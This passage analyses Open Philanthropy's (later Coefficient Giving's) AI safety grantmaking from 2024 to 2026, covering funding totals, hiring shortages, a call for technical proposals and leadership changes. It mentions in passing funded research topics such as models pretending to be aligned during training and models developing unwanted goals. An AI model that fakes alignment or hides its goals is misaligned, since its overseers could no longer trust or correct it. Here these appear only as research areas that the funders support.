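In October 2024 an outside analyst found only $28 million in technical safety grants for the year so far in the grants database. About 68% was for evaluations and benchmarks. The analyst calculated that technical funding had fallen since 2022, and that funding for everything except evaluations had fallen by about 80%.

Nadeau replied that two months of the year remained and that some approved grants were not yet in the database. The $28 million figure was therefore too low to compare with earlier years. The later totals are $18 million to $22 million higher, which supports his explanation.

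The reported 80% fall also depends on what counts as technical safety. If 32% of the $28 million, or about $9 million, went to work other than evaluations, an 80% fall implies about $45 million in 2022. But Cotra estimated only about $25 million for all technical grants that year. The analyst had divided AI grants into policy and non-policy, mostly by title, and so probably counted work that Cotra did not.

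The later totals put spending outside agent benchmarks at about half the analyst's implied figure for 2022, and close to Cotra's. The evidence supports little or no growth in that spending better than a collapse.

The two also disagreed about whether benchmarks were a good use of the money. The analyst worried that benchmarks would show when dangerous AI systems had arrived, but would not stop anyone from building them or prompt any action. Nadeau agreed that evaluations do not themselves create new ways to make AI safer, but he argued that evidence of what models can do, and how fast they are improving, could persuade people to put more effort into safeguards.

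This emphasis was deliberate. A year earlier, in *AMA*, Cotra expected well over half the value of the team's 2023 grants to come from showing that models had dangerous abilities or had developed unwanted goals during ordinary training. Her argument, like Nadeau's, depends on companies and governments acting on the results.

#### A failed search and an admission of slowness

In 2024, Cotra decided to focus on tracking AI capabilities and planning for the possible arrival of transformative AI within a few years. Open Philanthropy searched externally for a senior replacement with extensive technical safety experience but did not find one. Peter Favaloro, who was already on the staff, took over the program in late 2024. He had worked with Berger on methods for comparing global health grants.

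While building the new team, Favaloro answered a critic who guessed that Open Philanthropy had perhaps one full-time technical grantmaker. He agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had excessively limited spending over the past year or two, partly because technical people were hard to hire. He had since hired several junior grantmakers. He also said that staff looking for missed opportunities had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding.

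In March 2025 Berger called the 2024 rate of technical spending "too slow" and wrote that Open Philanthropy should have expanded earlier. He blamed the difficulty of hiring qualified senior people and disappointing results from past technical grants. Open Philanthropy had also been slow to recognize that better AI models made technical research more useful, because researchers could now test predictions about dangerous behavior on real systems. He saw a similar delay in information security, which includes protecting AI models from theft. Open Philanthropy had taken an early interest in the field, but no one on staff was clearly responsible for it.

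The failed search and Cotra's account of working almost alone support the hiring explanation. Berger's disappointment with earlier grants means that low spending was also partly a choice, since leadership could have made this hiring a higher priority. Favaloro's report of few ready projects may mean that the field could not yet use much more money, or that his team missed good projects because it had little time to meet researchers or invite applications. The team's 2025 call for technical proposals directly tested how many good projects there were.

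## 2025: technical safety giving triples and the AI program is reorganized

In 2025 Open Philanthropy made more than 200 technical safety grants worth $157 million, up from $46 million in 2024. In his annual letter for Coefficient Giving, Berger partly credited the call for technical proposals that Favaloro's team opened in early 2025. The team ran the call partly as an experiment to gauge demand for funding, and encouraged people to apply even if they were unsure they would accept a grant.

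### The call for technical proposals

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* listed 21 research areas, marked eight as favorites, and warned that three others would be held to a higher standard. Open Philanthropy first expected to spend about $40 million on the call over five months, with much more available if the applications were good enough.

| Group of research areas | Areas | Favorites | Higher standard |
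|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing weaknesses in AI systems' safeguards | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehavior, such as pretending to be aligned during training | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Understanding and using what happens inside a model | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Principled ways to predict how a model will behave | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Other approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Staff said the list leaned toward subjects their own evaluators knew well, and they did not present it as a list of the most important areas in the field.

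The application process had four steps:

1. The applicant sent a 300-word expression of interest, and staff aimed to reply within two weeks.
2. Staff asked promising applicants for more detail, including a research plan, timeline and budget.
3. Staff held a short video call about small grants and longer discussions about large ones.
4. Staff tried to reach a decision within about two months.

The two months originally ran from the application. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a later version, counted them from the full proposal, which gave staff more time. Applications closed on April 15, but the form stayed open until July 15 for people staff had asked to revise and resubmit. Late applicants were held to a higher standard and got slower replies, because most staff had moved on to later stages of the work.

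Open Philanthropy also changed its approval process for this call so the team could move faster. Berger did not describe the change, but he wrote that other teams were considering something similar. The organization later loosened its rules more widely. By September 2026, according to Coefficient Giving, a typical grant needed active approval from only one person besides its main investigator.

### Grant sizes and the team's workload

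The average technical grant in 2025 was somewhat below $785,000 ($157 million divided by 200), compared with about $600,000 for the 2022 alignment awards. Individual grants varied widely in size, and Open Philanthropy expected most grants under the 2025 call to fall between $50,000 and $5 million.

The $157 million covers all technical grants, including general support for established research groups, and Berger did not say how much came from the call. If $40 million of this came from the call, it accounts for just over a third of the $111 million increase, and other technical grants reached $117 million, about two and a half times the 2024 total. If other grants grew less than that, spending on the call must have exceeded the $40 million first planned.

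Three grantmakers handled Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants in late 2025. The team expected to give more than $130 million that year, according to the job advertisement *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*. If the three investigated all the year's grants, each handled more than one grant a week, totaling about $52 million for the year.

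One of them, Jake Mendel, had joined about a year earlier. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025), he wrote that the team had tripled its headcount in a year and roughly tripled its grants. The amount granted per person therefore stayed about the same, unlike in 2019–2022, when, by Berger's figures, grants grew much faster than staff.

Mendel also thought the extra money was doing about as much good per dollar as before. That is the team's judgment of its own grants, made before most of the research could have produced results. Mendel spent most of his time trying to get better proposals, for example by pitching research ideas to promising people. In one case, a researcher asked him for $10,000 of computing, and their discussions led to a $1 million grant for a more ambitious project.

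### Money and talent as the new limits

Berger attributed the increase to a change in the main obstacle to technical safety research. Open Philanthropy had once doubted that the field had research approaches worth funding on a large scale. By early 2025, Berger thought better models had largely removed that obstacle, leaving money and talent as the main limits.

The 2025 results support this view. Favaloro had reported finding surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. A year later his team was giving more than three times as much and still did not have time to investigate all the promising proposals. This suggests that the team had missed good projects, or that more appear when a funder asks for them. The team could also have given more because it lowered its standard, and only Mendel's assessment is evidence against this.

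The argument is weaker for AI systems far more capable than people. Staff wrote in the call that they were far from confident that any existing safety technique would work on such systems, and that the problem seemed to need fundamental research. But they held new approaches to aligning these systems to a higher standard. So research ideas may still have been scarce for the hardest part of the problem.

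It seems that a new hire could also change which research the team supported, as well as how much. Another grantmaker, commenting on Mendel's post, thought Open Philanthropy would have made fewer and worse grants in theory and interpretability without Mendel, who knew those subjects far better. An outside commenter argued that most of the grantmakers didn't understand the hardest alignment problems in detail, and so rarely funded the work that specialists in those problems favored.

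### Governance and capacity building

Coefficient Giving has not published separate 2025 totals for governance or capacity building. Subtracting technical safety from the official $351 million leaves $194 million, which covers security and capacity building and may also include some governance grants.

Individual grants show little about how the remaining $194 million was divided. The grants to FAR.AI and the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator listed by Longterm Wiki total about $7.7 million, or about 4% of that amount.

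The evidence on governance giving is mostly indirect. The team had opened its first public call for proposals in 2024, and normally preferred to start new grantees at $200,000 to $2 million a year. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance says staff expected to "continue growing" governance giving in 2026, which implies it had already been rising. A later $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, gives some idea of scale. Coefficient Giving described the award as more than double its support over the previous four years, so Epoch had received less than $34 million in that time.

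### New leadership and a new program name

Emily Oehlsen took over the AI teams in March 2025, when Berger announced her promotion to president. She had joined in 2021 and overseen more than $900 million in grants while leading the global health and wellbeing division. She had also been in charge of biosecurity since mid-2024. Like Berger and Favaloro, she came to AI from the global health side of the organization.

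Favaloro led technical safety and Muehlhauser led governance. Claire Zabel, who had led capacity building in 2023, started a new team to plan for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within the next few years. In March 2026 she was still recruiting for it and deciding which projects to pursue first. The other AI teams each cover a subject and support work that could be useful whether transformative AI arrives early or late.

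Berger at first doubted that AI risk was as important or as easy to reduce as his colleagues believed, and each year he half expected progress to slow. By early 2026 he thought that people who expected very capable AI soon had made much better predictions than he had. He still wanted to support a range of work, because Coefficient Giving had no single theory of how to make AI go well.

On October 15, 2025, Open Philanthropy renamed its AI program from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI." According to Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025), some people had wrongly concluded from the old name that the organization opposed AI or technological progress in general. Staff also wanted room to fund work on the potential benefits of AI, though they still expected most of the best opportunities to involve preventing catastrophes. Two smaller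 reasons were that the new name was shorter and that it described what the program was for rather than against.

The program kept the same grantmaking areas, priorities and standards, so the new name does not explain the growth in giving. In a separate note for the online forum LessWrong, Open Philanthropy said that its views on the danger of losing control of AI had not changed, and that it still found human extinction from loss of control "scarily plausible." But it also cared about other risks and about AI's benefits, so its priorities differed somewhat from those of people who thought loss of control mattered far more than anything else.

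### Departures and competition for staff

Ajeya Cotra, Tom Davidson and Joseph Carlsmith all left during 2025. They were among the longest-serving staff working on broad questions of AI strategy, and had written the three reports of 2020–2021 on whether transformative AI might come within a couple of decades. Berger was sad to lose them but thought the growing number of other places to do such work was a good sign. He gave as examples Forethought, a research group, and METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

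The departures weakened grantmaking as well as research. Berger wrote that a good theoretical paper, for instance on using AI to do safety research, was still far from a plan for what to fund. He wanted researchers who could turn outside work into grantmaking strategy, and listed rebuilding an AI research team as a possible priority for 2026.

AI companies still made hiring harder. Some candidates thought safety work at a company would do about as much good as grantmaking, and they could earn millions of dollars a year there. Coefficient Giving did not plan to match that pay but was considering ways to make its own more competitive. In late 2025 it advertised starting pay for technical grantmakers ranging from about $126,000 for the most junior role to about $287,000 for the most senior, with more possible for exceptional candidates.

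Mendel said the team hoped to hire three or four technical grantmakers in that round, but might not find enough candidates who met its standard. When he received his own offer in 2024, he was the only candidate left. He thought the main problem was still that few researchers wanted to leave research. The team planned to lower its hiring standard slightly, but feared that lowering it much further would do lasting harm. Mendel admitted that this might be the wrong tradeoff.

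The team can also bring in staff through MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers. In MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, the team offers fellows places as junior grantmakers who help lead investigations.

### Plans and results in 2026

Coefficient Giving planned to hire about 70 people across all causes in 2026. Nearly every fund had a larger budget, but Berger warned in March that AI giving might not increase dramatically. Grantmakers could expand support for existing grantees or help start organizations that could use much more money in 2027 and 2028. Starting an organization takes far more staff time per dollar at first, but Berger preferred long-term growth if it conflicted with short-term growth.

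The governance team had already made this choice. It had hoped to keep its call for proposals open indefinitely, but closed it on January 25, 2026, so that staff could spend more time finding and filling gaps in the field themselves. Muehlhauser explained in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that many important gaps had not attracted good applications, so his team identified projects it thought should exist, looked for founders and helped them start. He would have preferred to have enough staff to keep the call open too. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, he also sought recruiters to help with the search.

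Muehlhauser expected a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year, and possibly more than $100 million, well above the 2023 expectation for a new policy specialist. He wrote that hiring rounds routinely ended with fewer hires than planned, and that the current round had drawn too few applications by its original deadline.

One commenter doubted that a lack of grantmakers could be holding back so much money. The commenter had sometimes worked as a temporary evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another AI safety funder, whose evaluators direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work. The commenter could also name five organizations that could put another $10 million to good use.

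Muehlhauser replied that a good organization might still lack money because it wanted other donors, or because Coefficient Giving thought an extra grant would do too little good per dollar. In other cases, his staff had funded the group recently or had not had time to review it again. He also expected his team to spend most of its new staff time on strategy and starting projects, which take much longer than judging applications.

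For the reasons given in this reply, hiring temporary evaluators would not solve the whole problem. But the reply also supports part of the objection, since some groups that could use more money were only waiting for a review.

The two also discussed how much experience applicants needed. A colleague had suggested about six years or more, but Muehlhauser said he had hired four people straight out of university or around the time of graduate school. He could hire only so many people like them without more experienced managers. Another commenter pointed out that all four had attended Harvard or Oxford.

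AI giving soon grew far more than Berger had warned it might. In May Muehlhauser expected Good Ventures to make around $1 billion in AI grants during 2026, and other donors to add to that. In September Oehlsen reported that Coefficient Giving was on track to commit more than $1 billion to technical safety, security and capacity building. It had committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025.

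Much larger grants help explain the jump. Most of the catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million that the organization had ever made came in 2026. The largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organization called Resolution, exceeded all technical safety giving in 2025. Redwood Research was to receive more than $70 million over two years and Epoch $68 million over three, so grantees' yearly budgets will grow less than the 2026 total suggests.

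Coefficient Giving also made decisions faster by shortening investigations and removing approval steps, especially for grants clearly above its funding bar. Staff approved $10 million for a mathematician's new AI safety institute 12 days after the first conversation. In September the organization opened *Project Tailwind*, a public call for founders of ambitious AI safety projects, which it listed as still open in a later update.

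In July Coefficient Giving announced that Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the think tank Institute for Progress, had become its first managing director of public policy. He took charge of its work on US AI policy, its government relations and a fund for economic growth, and began hiring grantmakers and a chief of staff in Washington.

It is too early to say whether the plan to hire about 70 people succeeded. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates the number of AI safety staff but gives no earlier figure, so it does not show how many people joined in 2026. In September Oehlsen still described staff time as the main limit on the AI and biosecurity teams' impact.
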